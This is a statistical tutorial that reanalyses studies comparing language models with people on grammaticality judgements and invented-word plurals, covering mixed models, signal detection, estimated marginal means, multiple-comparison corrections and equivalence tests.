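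The two sides disagree partly because they studied different situations. Both simulated continuous outcomes such as reaction times, which carry more information than right-or-wrong answers. Barr and colleagues accept that using the data to simplify a model may be easier to justify when answers are right or wrong. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* found that an unnecessarily complex item structure reduced power only slightly, and notes that this is inconsistent with Matuschek and colleagues' result.

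*The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models* found that leaving out a slope distorted only the standard errors of the predictor concerned, which suggests that an analyst can safely include slopes only for the effects of interest. According to *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models*, however, João Veríssimo's work supports the maximal approach, because including a slope for only one of two correlated predictors can overstate the evidence for an effect. In the conditionals study, half of the critical items and half of the control items are standard sentences, so prompt and conditional are uncorrelated and this problem should be small.

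For that study, both approaches lead to the same first step. A slope for prompt by unit is essential under Barr's rule because the main conclusion depends on it. Matuschek and colleagues' procedure would almost certainly keep it too, since the language models differ so widely in how they handle critical items. The model would then have ten parameters instead of eight:

`accuracy ~ prompt * conditional + prompt * agent + (1 + prompt | unit) + (1 | item)`

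If the software could not fit this model, Barr and colleagues would advise removing the correlation between intercepts and slopes but keeping the slope. Bolker notes that a fit with a variance or correlation estimated at its limit is theoretically valid, although some later calculations become harder, so such an estimate is not always a reason to simplify the model further.

Even this model would assume that the units' shifts follow a normal distribution. But 12 systems followed the truth table and eight treated "if" as "if and only if", so the language models' shifts on critical standard items probably form two clusters, with few systems near the average. The typical language model in the table of probabilities, with 40% on those items, may therefore resemble hardly any of the 25 the researchers tested.

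## Grammaticality judgements of 80 sentences: chance, response bias and repeated prompts

On a yes/no test, a respondent can score 50% by guessing or by saying yes to everything. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) encountered both in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, when they asked 80 people and three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and ChatGPT, whether English sentences were grammatical. They ran the tests between November 2022 and February 2023. The scores are now out of date, but the statistical problems arise in any test with two possible answers.

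### The test

The 80 sentences cover eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences each. "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" counts as ungrammatical because it compares a number of couples with one person. The researchers asked each language model about every sentence ten times, in random order. Each person judged only the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times each, by pressing C for correct or N for not correct.

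| | Units | Sentences per unit | Answers per sentence | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3 | 80 | 10 | 2,400 |
| People | 80 | 10 | 10 | 8,000 |

The total for people leaves out the attention checks.

### Testing the intercept against chance

The researchers first fitted a GLMM with no predictors to the language models' accuracy. Its intercept was 0.585 (z = 2.61, p = 0.009), and they concluded that the models were above chance. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, so a positive intercept means that more than half the answers to a typical sentence are correct. Zero is the right comparison only because there are two possible answers. With four options, chance is 25%, and the analyst has to test the intercept against ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10.

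An intercept of 0.585 corresponds to 64% accuracy on a typical sentence, but the models' average accuracy was 57.2%. Accuracy averaged over sentences is always closer to 50% than accuracy on a typical sentence, and a short derivation gives the approximate size of the difference.

1. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−x) is almost identical to Φ(0.588x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below x. The two never differ by more than about one percentage point.
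2. For a sentence with shift b, the probability of a correct answer is therefore about P(Z < 0.588(β + b)), which is the same as P(Z − 0.588b < 0.588β).
3. Across sentences, b is normal with variance σ². Z − 0.588b is then also normal, with variance 1 + 0.588²σ² = 1 + 0.346σ².
4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an average probability of Φ(0.588β/√(1 + 0.346σ²)). By step 1, the log-odds of this average are about β/√(1 + 0.346σ²).

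An average accuracy of 57.2% has log-odds of 0.290. The intercept is 0.585/0.290 = 2.02 times as large, so 1 + 0.346σ² = 2.02², which gives σ ≈ 3.0. (Calculating the average numerically, without the approximation, gives 2.7.)

This estimate of σ is rough, and the published standard error, 0.585/2.61 = 0.224, suggests a smaller one. With 80 sentences, the standard error should be at least σ/√80, so σ can hardly exceed 2.0. A σ of 2 would imply an average accuracy of about 59%, less than two percentage points above the observed accuracy. Small departures from the model's assumptions can therefore change the implied σ a lot. The assumption that sentence difficulty follows a single normal distribution clearly fails, because the grammatical sentences were much easier than the ungrammatical ones.

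If the shifts are normal, the typical and the average probability are always on the same side of 50%, so the chance test leads to the same conclusion for both. When chance isn't 50%, they can fall on opposite sides of it. For example, on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, an intercept of −1.3 and σ = 2 give an accuracy of 21% on a typical item but about 31% on average.

### Equal averages and opposite profiles

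Adding the language model as a predictor did not significantly improve the fit (χ²(2) = 2.97, p = 0.227). The three systems had similar average accuracy but very different patterns of answers. The article gives each system's overall accuracy and its share of yes answers. Half of the sentences are grammatical, so these two figures determine the system's accuracy on the grammatical and on the ungrammatical sentences. For davinci3, accuracy on the grammatical sentences, where yes is the correct answer, is 0.891 + 0.556 − 0.5 = 0.947.

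| | Average accuracy | Yes answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

Compared with davinci2, davinci3 was 26 points better on grammatical sentences and 33 points worse on ungrammatical ones, so the differences almost cancel out in the average. Adding the language model and its interaction with grammaticality to a GLMM that already contained grammaticality improved the fit by χ²(4) = 235.84. The main effect of language model, which was not significant, accounts for 2.97 of this on two degrees of freedom, and the interaction accounts for about 232.9 on the other two. The study of conditional sentences also had a large interaction and a non-significant main effect.

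The table also shows the limits of testing accuracy on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately against chance. Dentella and colleagues report that no system was above chance on ungrammatical sentences, but a score of 16.5% is far below chance. A strong preference for answering yes can explain such a score, but guessing cannot.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well respondents tell two kinds of stimulus apart from how readily they say yes. In the simplest version, each sentence produces an impression of how well-formed it is. The impressions vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is higher for grammatical sentences by an amount d′, the sensitivity. The respondent says yes whenever the impression exceeds a criterion. Let H be the share of yes answers to grammatical sentences, F the share of yes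 answers to ungrammatical ones, and z the inverse of Φ. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where c is the position of the criterion. It is zero for a respondent without bias and negative for one who leans towards yes.

For davinci3, H = 0.947 and F = 1 − 0.165 = 0.835. Their z values are 1.62 and 0.97, so d′ = 0.64 and c = −1.30. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, accuracy would be Φ(d′/2) = 63%.

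| | d′ | c | Accuracy without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 0.47 | −0.26 | 59% |
| davinci3 | 0.64 | −1.30 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 0.45 | −0.69 | 59% |

The system with the lowest accuracy had the highest sensitivity (d′), although the differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. All three systems had a slight ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and they differed mainly in response bias.

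A GLMM can make the same separation if it predicts the answer "yes" instead of a correct answer:

`yes ~ grammatical * model + (1 | sentence)`

The coefficient for grammatical then measures sensitivity in log-odds, and differences between models in how often they answer yes are differences in bias. In a GLMM of accuracy, the average log-odds of a correct answer across the two kinds of sentence is half the sensitivity, and the difference between the two kinds is twice the bias. The effect of grammaticality on accuracy (χ²(1) = 68.41) therefore tests for a yes-bias, and the large interaction tests whether the bias differed between systems.

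On grammatical sentences, people and language models did not differ significantly (β = 0.48, z = 0.48). The interaction, which is people's additional advantage on ungrammatical sentences, was 1.94 (z = 15.46). The implied standard errors are 1.0 and 0.125. The first is large enough to suggest a random intercept for units, since there were only three language models. The second is so small that the GLMM must have lacked a random slope for grammaticality by unit, the kind of omission that also affected the study of conditional sentences. Without this slope, the GLMM treats all three language models as having the same yes-bias.

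The three systems varied widely in how much more accurate they were on grammatical than on ungrammatical sentences. The gap in log-odds was 0.84 for davinci2, 4.50 for davinci3 and 2.27 for ChatGPT. These gaps have a standard deviation of 1.8, so the standard error of an average over three such systems is at least 1.8/√3 = 1.1, nearly nine times the published one. The z value of 15.46 would fall to about 1.8, which is not significant with three systems (p is about 0.2 on a t distribution with two degrees of freedom). The study is good evidence that these three systems accepted too many ungrammatical sentences, but it can't establish the size of the problem in language models generally.

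### Ten answers to one prompt

A system that misjudges a sentence once will probably misjudge it again, so its ten answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about its grammar. On average, 1.84 of a system's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more common answer. People became more accurate with repetition, but the language models' overall accuracy did not improve.

A random intercept for sentences covers only part of this dependence, because it is the same for every system. If davinci3 always accepts a sentence that ChatGPT usually rejects, the answers are also related within each combination of system and sentence. The missing random term is

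`(1 | model:sentence)`

which gives every such combination its own shift. The 2023 article leaves its formulas to its online code, but the authors' follow-up prints formulas for the same design, and they do not contain this term.

Suppose two systems are right about 70% of the time and equally good on average, but each has its own shift for every sentence, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. With 80 sentences and ten answers per sentence from each system, a GLMM without a term for these shifts would show a significant difference between the systems about a quarter of the time. With fifty answers per sentence, it would show one more than half of the time.

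Dentella and colleagues also ran an analysis with one data point for each system and sentence: the system's preferred answer. This analysis has no repeats, so it does not need the missing term.

| Effect on accuracy | All ten answers | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | χ²(1) = 68.41 | χ²(1) = 82.59 |
| Language model × grammaticality | χ²(2) ≈ 232.9 | χ²(2) = 27.40 |

The statistic for the interaction fell by a factor of 8.5 when the number of answers fell by a factor of ten, roughly as expected if the first analysis had treated the repeats as independent. The evidence for an effect of grammaticality did not weaken in the same way, because grammaticality varies between sentences and the random intercept for sentences already prevents ten answers to one sentence from counting as ten sentences.

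The second column corrects the first but also changes the outcome. A sentence with six yes answers and four no answers now counts as a yes, which exaggerates any tendency. The share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and davinci3 reached 100% on grammatical sentences. To keep the original outcome, an analyst should use all the answers and add the missing term. The interaction would almost certainly remain significant, since even a test statistic of 27.40 has a p-value of about one in a million.

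### The minimal-pair objection

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the test measured more than grammar, because a language model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means to answer the question. Speakers can use a rule correctly without being able to describe it, and the same may be true of language models.

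They therefore measured the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to sentences. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that used nearly the same words and differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. A model passed if it gave the grammatical version of this *minimal pair* a higher probability. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also did poorly on centre embedding, with 47.1% accuracy. The more surprising (less probable) a sentence was for a model compared with its counterpart, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

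Some of people's apparent errors may be dialect differences. For example, 43% of people accepted sentences of the same type as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which is labelled ungrammatical. On the pronoun items, one group of people agreed with the researchers' labels and another accepted everything, including "themselves" for a single person. A random intercept for units treats the second group as less accurate, but its members may speak a variety of English in which these sentences are grammatical.

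Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the instructions that people had received, which asked for C or N. The yes-bias disappeared for davinci3 but not for davinci2, and both remained near chance. In signal detection terms, the new wording shifted davinci3's criterion but did not noticeably increase its sensitivity. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were more accurate than people.

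In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that people had judged single sentences, while the language models now only had to rank two. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as the original scores. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) extended this analysis to 13 open models, for which the best thresholds classified 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

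In their reply, Leivada and colleagues also criticised the scoring of the repeated test. Hu and colleagues had counted one language model's answer, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a C. After marking such answers as wrong, Leivada and colleagues again found that people did better than davinci2 and davinci3. They accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher, but pointed out that the test sentences had been online before those models were tested.

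A language model can score nearly perfectly on pairs of sentences and near chance when a single threshold is used. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, depends on the sentence's length and topic as well as its grammar. Suppose that these other factors give surprisal a standard deviation of 12 across sentences, and that a grammatical error adds 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Within a pair, the other factors cancel out, and the ungrammatical version has the higher surprisal 95% of the time. A single threshold does not remove these factors, so the best possible accuracy is about 58%. Pairing removes the variation between sentences, just as giving everyone the same questions removes differences in question difficulty from a comparison.

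Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) formalised this argument in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. They treat a sentence's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the speaker makes an error in expressing it. A correct sentence with an unusual message can therefore be less probable than an incorrect sentence with a common one. The theory predicts that probability thresholds will work badly, and tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B confirmed this. Accuracy on pairs was about 80%. For unpaired sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one was at most 75%, even after adjustments for length and word frequency.

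The failure of a threshold does not show that davinci2 and davinci3 lacked grammatical knowledge. Leivada and colleagues are still right about the comparison with people, because a language model's 95% on pairs and a person's 76% on single sentences come from different tasks, and no GLMM can make them measure the same thing.

### The 2025 follow-up

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, asked whether larger models would do better on four of the eight phenomena. They tested Bard and ChatGPT-4 in September 2023 and reused the earlier answers from ChatGPT-3.5. Each system again judged every sentence ten times, for a total of 1,200 answers. ChatGPT-4 was clearly the most accurate, with 80.3% overall and 93.5% on grammatical sentences, which implies 67.1% on ungrammatical ones.

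Because this is above chance, the paper says that ChatGPT-4 did not show the yes-bias of the other systems. But a system can be above chance on both kinds of sentence and still be biased. ChatGPT-4 answered yes to 93.5% of the grammatical sentences and 32.9% of the ungrammatical ones, which gives c = −0.54, a stronger bias towards yes than davinci2's. The improvement was in its sensitivity, with a d′ of 2.0.

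The published GLMM for accuracy was

`accuracy ~ model + condition + (1 | phenomenon/sentence)`

where condition means grammatical or ungrammatical. R expands the last term into `(1 | phenomenon) + (1 | phenomenon:sentence)`, so each phenomenon has a shift, and each sentence has a further shift within its phenomenon. The preprint, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), had random intercepts for sentences only.

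| Effect on accuracy | Preprint, sentences only | Published, sentences nested in phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, χ²(2) | 104.40 | 104.40 |
| Condition, χ²(1) | 34.45 | 35.74 |
| Interaction, χ²(2) | 4.43 | 4.42 |

The change made little difference because the design is balanced. Each phenomenon has five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences, so a phenomenon's shift applies equally to both types and cancels out when they are compared. Assigning some of the variation to phenomena leaves slightly less between sentences, so the statistic for condition rises a little.

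Nesting would matter much more for a test against chance, where differences between phenomena do not cancel out. Suppose the variance between items is 2, of which 0.5 lies between phenomena. With 40 sentences, the standard error of the intercept is √(2/40) = 0.22 if the model leaves out phenomena and √(0.5/4 + 1.5/40) = 0.40 if it includes them. The nested intercept also does not allow the effect of condition to vary between phenomena, although it varied strongly in the 2023 study (χ²(7) = 102.91). That would require a random slope for condition by phenomenon, and four phenomena are too few to estimate one well.

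The follow-up also leaves out the combination of language model and sentence. As expected, the statistic for language model falls by a factor of almost exactly ten, from 104.40 with all the answers to 10.51 with preferred answers, while the statistic for condition rises from 35.74 to 47.16.

Repeating the prompts added little information about ChatGPT-4's accuracy because its answers were so consistent. If its answers to each kind of sentence had been independent, consecutive answers to the same sentence would have differed 28% of the time, but they differed only 12.5% of the time. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between repeated answers, so ten answers to the same sentence contain as much information about accuracy as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.56), or about 1.7, independent answers.

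The comparison with people used the formula `accuracy ~ type * condition + (1 | phenomenon/sentence)`, where type means human or ChatGPT-4. People's average accuracy was 76.1%, significantly below ChatGPT-4's (β = −0.53, z = −3.77). The paper contrasts this with the 2023 study, which found no significant main effect of type, and takes it as strong evidence that model size matters. The coefficients, 0.48 in the 2023 study and −0.53 in the later one, are about the same size, though they have opposite signs and refer to slightly different comparisons. Only the later coefficient is significant, because its standard error is 0.14 instead of 1.0. The later formula also has no random intercept for units.

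The analysis can reasonably treat ChatGPT-4, a single system, as a fixed effect, but it should still treat people as random. Only 40 of the 80 people had judged these four phenomena. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the comprehension test, differences between them contribute a standard error of 1.5/√40 = 0.24. The total standard error is then √(0.14² + 0.24²) = 0.28 and z is about −1.9, just short of significance. ChatGPT-4 appears to have been at least as accurate as people on these sentences, but the evidence that it was better is weak.

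### How much the task explains

Later research supports part of Hu and colleagues' explanation for the poor scores of 2023. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared probabilities with explicit questions in 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the pairs built from the 80 sentences and a larger set. Probabilities generally gave higher scores, with a smaller advantage in larger models. For grammaticality judgements, the statistical support for this decrease with model size is weak (p = 0.046). The GLMM estimated a random intercept and three random slopes from five model families and had no random effects for items.

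Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that the advantage of probabilities over prompts can reverse. The study tested 17 models on emphasis, such as whether "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" or "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" better answers a question about who received the book. Probabilities worked better than prompts in small models, but in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of two sentences was better gave much higher scores than probabilities did. Pasternak suggests that language models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so even well-placed capitals are improbable. Replacing the capitals and other usual markers with random symbols lowered the probability scores proportionally more than the prompt scores.

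Yes/no questions generally gave lower scores than a choice between two sentences. Under Pasternak's scoring, a model passed if its log-odds of saying yes were higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. A constant preference for yes raises both log-odds equally, so this bias alone does not explain the lower scores.

Capable models can also judge single sentences. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 typically rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. It scored 100% on two English constructions and 83% on a third, but only 29% on the third construction in Norwegian, so results for English prompts may not hold for other languages.

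Language models may represent grammaticality in single sentences as well as in comparisons, despite their low scores with thresholds. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity, using ordinary English sentences and versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, even when the sentences were unpaired, but it was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible ones. It also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the chance that an acceptable Italian sentence scored higher than an unacceptable one was 70% with the classifier, compared with 56% with probability. This is still far from perfect, and a model may not use this information when it answers.

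Probability has its own weakness as a measure of grammar, because it also depends on meaning. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared "a glass of cold water" with the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold" and the absurd "a glass of cold laptops". All eight models consistently assigned lower probabilities to absurd sentences than to ungrammatical ones. A low probability is therefore evidence of a grammatical error only if the comparison keeps the meaning constant, as a good minimal pair does.

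The task seems to explain much of the failure of davinci2 and davinci3, because both models ranked most pairs correctly but scored near chance on both versions of the direct question. The yes-bias was partly a product of the wording, and language models do not always have it. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight recent models about moral stories in six languages and found a preference for *no* in every combination of model and language. They asked each question in both directions, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Averaged over models and languages, support for a judgement was 22 percentage points lower when the question named that judgement than when it named the opposite. Grammaticality tests could use the same method by asking whether a sentence is correct half of the time and whether it contains an error the other half,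 so that a constant preference for either answer would no longer favour grammatical or ungrammatical sentences.

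## Plurals of invented words: comparing humans and language models by adjusted means

A test that asks respondents to produce a word avoids the yes-bias, because someone who always gives the same answer gets nearly everything wrong. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six language models for the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They concluded that the models were about as accurate as people. That conclusion depends on leaving out one of the six models and on treating a non-significant difference as no difference.

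### The test

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children an imaginary creature called a wug and asked them to name two of them. A child who answers "wugs" must know the rule for plurals, since the word is invented. Pantelidou and colleagues invented 30 nouns for each language, half with two syllables and half with three, by changing a consonant at the start of a real word. The English ones include "sottle" and "rospital". Respondents read that a sottle appeared in a garden yesterday and another today, then typed the word for two of them.

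| | Units | Languages per unit | Words per unit | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160 | 1 | 30 | 4,800 |
| Language models | 6 | 4 | 120 | 720 |

Forty native speakers of each language took the test between March and May 2025. The six language models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT. Each language had its own set of test words, which was the same for people and language models.

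The researchers excluded people who got fewer than half of the words right but did not apply this rule to language models. Excluding low scorers raises the human average. The remaining Spanish speakers averaged 95.7%. If two excluded speakers had each scored 20%, keeping them would have lowered the average to 92.1%.

The researchers also marked misspellings and typing errors as wrong. Some people typed "computer" for "fomputer", and others answered "yes" as if the prompt were a question. The language models made no such errors, so the human scores reflect typing and attention as well as grammar.

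### Estimated marginal means

The researchers compared people and language models using estimated marginal means, which they calculated with the R package emmeans. The package guide *Basics of estimated marginal means* describes the calculation in three steps.

1. Fit a model to the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcome for every combination of the factors, such as people in Catalan or language models in Greek. This set of combinations is the reference grid.
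3. Average the predictions over the factors that are not of interest, giving each combination the same weight.

The adjusted mean can differ greatly from the raw average if the groups have different amounts of data in each combination. In the invented example below, people gave most of their answers in an easy language and AI systems gave most of theirs in a hard one.

| | Easy language | Hard language | Raw accuracy | Equal weights |
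|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 270 of 300 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| AI systems | 95 of 100 (95%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The AI systems are more accurate than the humans in both languages, but their raw overall accuracy is lower because three quarters of their answers are in the harder language. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. When the two languages are weighted equally, the AI systems are ahead by 7.5 points. The emmeans documentation describes estimated marginal means of unbalanced data as essentially the averages that a balanced experiment would have produced.

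Equal weights suit an experiment in which every condition matters equally. To describe a real population, an analyst may prefer to weight each combination by how common it is. The adjusted means also depend on the model. If the model has no interaction between agent and language, the estimated gap in log-odds between people and AI systems will be the same in every language, even if the gap in the data varies.

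### Contrasts and odds ratios

For a logistic model, emmeans normally averages the predictions in log-odds. In the invented example, the people's mean is (2.20 + 0.41)/2 = 1.30 and the AI systems' mean is (2.94 + 0.85)/2 = 1.90. A *contrast* is a difference between such means, here 0.59 when calculated from the unrounded means. Raising e to the power of the contrast gives an odds ratio of e^0.59 = 1.8, so the AI systems' odds of a right answer are 1.8 times the people's.

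An odds ratio can be much larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. In an example from the emmeans guide to transformations, the estimated probability of pain was 87% with a placebo and 21% with a treatment. The first probability is 4.1 times the second, but the odds ratio is 24.

When mean log-odds are converted to probabilities, the order of the steps affects the result. Averaging the log-odds first gives means of 1.30 and 1.90, which convert to 78.6% and 86.9%. Converting to probabilities first and then averaging gives 75.0% and 82.5%. The software can do either, so authors need to state which they used.

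The second reason is that, in a mixed model, the converted mean describes a typical item and unit, and average accuracy is closer to 50%, as in the study of grammaticality judgements. The package offers an approximate correction, which adds

½ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · σ²

to the probability p, where σ² is the total variance of the random shifts. In the guide's example of a cattle disease, with σ = 0.91, the correction raises the estimated rate from 18.2% to 22.2%, close to the observed 21.9%. It breaks down when the shifts vary a lot, and a later version of the emmeans documentation includes a warning about this. With p = 80% and σ = 3, the formula gives 37%, although the true average is about 66%. Averaging the predictions numerically over the distribution of the shifts avoids the problem.

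### The gap in each language

Pantelidou and colleagues left BERT out of their comparisons by language, for reasons discussed below. The contrasts are people minus language models, so a negative number means people did worse. The odds ratios and intervals are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Language | Contrast | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
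| English | −1.948 | 0.736 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.60 | 0.0081 |
| Spanish | −0.975 | 0.884 | 0.38 | 0.07 to 2.1 | 0.2701 |
| Catalan | 0.986 | 0.593 | 2.7 | 0.84 to 8.6 | 0.0964 |
| Greek | 0.708 | 0.635 | 2.0 | 0.58 to 7.0 | 0.2652 |

In English, a person's odds of a right answer were about one seventh of a language model's. A person with the English speakers' average accuracy of 84.8% has odds of 5.6 to 1. Multiplying these by seven gives 39 to 1, or an accuracy of 97.5%. Some of this gap comes from typing errors. Some may also come from marking "sungi" as a wrong plural of "sungus", although the plural of "fungus" is usually "fungi".

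Estimated accuracy is higher for language models in English and Spanish, and for people in Catalan and Greek. The interaction between agent and language is highly significant (χ² = 28.3), but the mixed model seems to have had no random slope for language, so the statistic is probably too large, as it probably was for the interactions in the earlier studies.

Because the contrasts differ in sign, any overall figure depends on how the languages are weighted. If all four are treated as equally important conditions, the average is (−1.948 − 0.975 + 0.986 + 0.708)/4 = −0.31, a small advantage for language models. Weighting by the article's speaker counts, which range from 1.5 billion for English to 8 million for Catalan, gives −1.68. This is the gap for a randomly chosen speaker, and English has about three quarters of the weight.

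### Correcting for several tests

If there were no real differences, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 18.5% of the time. The p-values in the table of contrasts are labelled as Tukey-adjusted, which normally protects against this.

The Tukey method compares every pair of means in a set. It is based on how far apart the highest and lowest means would be by chance if all the true means were equal. That distance grows with the number of means, so the threshold for z rises from 1.96 for two means to 2.57 for four. When the researchers compared people's accuracy across the four languages, for example, the adjustment raised the p-value for a z of 2.913 from 0.0036 to 0.0188.

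Within one language, however, there are only two means, one for people and one for language models. The distance between the highest and the lowest is then the difference between the two, and the threshold stays at 1.96. According to the emmeans documentation, the software adjusts each group of comparisons separately, so a group with two means gets no adjustment. The published p-values confirm this. The English contrast has z = −2.646, and its published p-value of 0.0081 matches the unadjusted p-value for that z.

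To correct for all four tests, the analyst has to tell the software to treat them as one family. The emmeans FAQ gives a command for this:

`summary(pairs(EMM), by = NULL, adjust = "sidak")`

EMM stands for estimated marginal means. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which gives 4 × 0.0081 = 0.032 for English. The Šidák correction in the command calculates 1 − (1 − 0.0081)⁴, which is also 0.032. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, which gives 0.032 for English and 0.29 for Catalan. The English difference remains significant, but the Bonferroni correction widens the interval for its odds ratio, which then runs from 0.02 to 0.90.

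A more serious concern is that each contrast includes only five language models. The p-values come from a normal distribution, which is suitable when there are many units. With a t distribution on four degrees of freedom, the English p-value would be 0.057 before correction and 0.23 after it. The t distribution is too strict if language models differ from each other about as much as people do, because the 160 people then help to estimate the variance. But five models are too few to check that assumption.

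### With and without BERT

The researchers also compared people and language models across all four languages combined, using three selections of systems. The coefficients from these comparisons are language models minus people, the opposite direction from the contrasts by language.

| Systems compared with people | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
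| All six | −1.609 | 0.661 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.73 | 0.015 |
| All except BERT | −0.181 | 0.623 | 0.83 | 0.25 to 2.8 | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT-4 only | −0.063 | 1.293 | 0.94 | 0.07 to 12 | 0.96 |

Including BERT is enough to change the conclusion. Adding a sixth system to five moves their average by a sixth of the new system's distance from it. The coefficient moved by 1.43, so BERT was about 6 × 1.43 = 8.6 below the average of the other systems on the log-odds scale. If units have a standard deviation of about 1.3, which roughly reproduces the standard errors in the last two rows, BERT is more than six standard deviations below that average. A normal distribution of shifts can't describe these six systems, and the researchers report that models including BERT failed some assumption checks.

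The low score is probably a poor measure of BERT's knowledge of plurals. BERT is a 2018 model from Google that fills a gap in a sentence with an entry from a fixed list of words and word fragments. A new word such as "sottles" is probably not on the list, so BERT would be very unlikely to give the right answer if the prompt had a single gap. The language models' recorded errors include "tree", "child" and "rain", which are typical of a system that chooses an existing word.

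There is a good case for leaving BERT out, since the rule that excluded people who got fewer than half of the words right would have excluded it too. The researchers reported results with and without it, which helps readers. It would have been better to decide before the test which systems were capable of the task, because excluding a system after seeing its score can also remove genuine failures. The study of conditional sentences kept a related model that got every item wrong, but that model was one of 25 systems and lowered the average by only about two percentage points.

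Including BERT also changed the conclusion about languages. With BERT included, the researchers reported a model without an interaction, in which people did significantly better across all languages. Such a model can estimate only one gap for all four languages. BERT scored close to zero in each language, so it provides almost no information about differences between them, and including it did not remove the other five systems' advantage in English.

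### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Pantelidou and colleagues write that the language models performed "remarkably similarly" to humans and matched their accuracy in three of the four languages. Their evidence is a set of p-values above 0.05. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one.

The comparison with ChatGPT-4 has the highest p-value, 0.96, and is the least informative. The 95% interval for the coefficient is −0.0625 ± 1.96 × 1.2927, or −2.60 to 2.47, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.07 to 12. If a person's accuracy is 92% (odds of 11 to 1), ChatGPT-4's accuracy would be 45% at the lower end of the interval and 99% at the upper end.

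The interval is wide because ChatGPT-4 is the only member of its group, so the standard error can't fall below the standard deviation between units, about 1.3, however many words ChatGPT-4 answers. This test is about a hypothetical population of systems like ChatGPT-4.

To draw a conclusion about ChatGPT-4 itself, the analyst should treat it as fixed, as with the same system in the study of grammaticality judgements. If it made about ten errors in its 120 answers, the standard error would be roughly 0.35 to 0.4, and the interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.4 to 2. That would be much more useful, though it would still allow for half or twice the odds.

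In Catalan, the difference is not significant (p = 0.096), but people's estimated odds were 2.7 times those of the language models, and the interval reaches 8.6. The study could not determine whether the language models matched people in Catalan, so it is inaccurate to say that they did.

### Equivalence tests

To show that two groups are about equal, a researcher has to state how large a difference would be too small to matter, and then test whether the true difference is smaller. This limit is the margin, δ. An equivalence test reverses the usual roles, since its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. emmeans' *Summaries, predictions, intervals, and tests for emmGrid* gives the statistic as

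(|estimate| − δ)/standard error,

with the p-value taken from the lower tail. It is known as the method of two one-sided tests, because the difference has to be significantly above −δ and significantly below +δ. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

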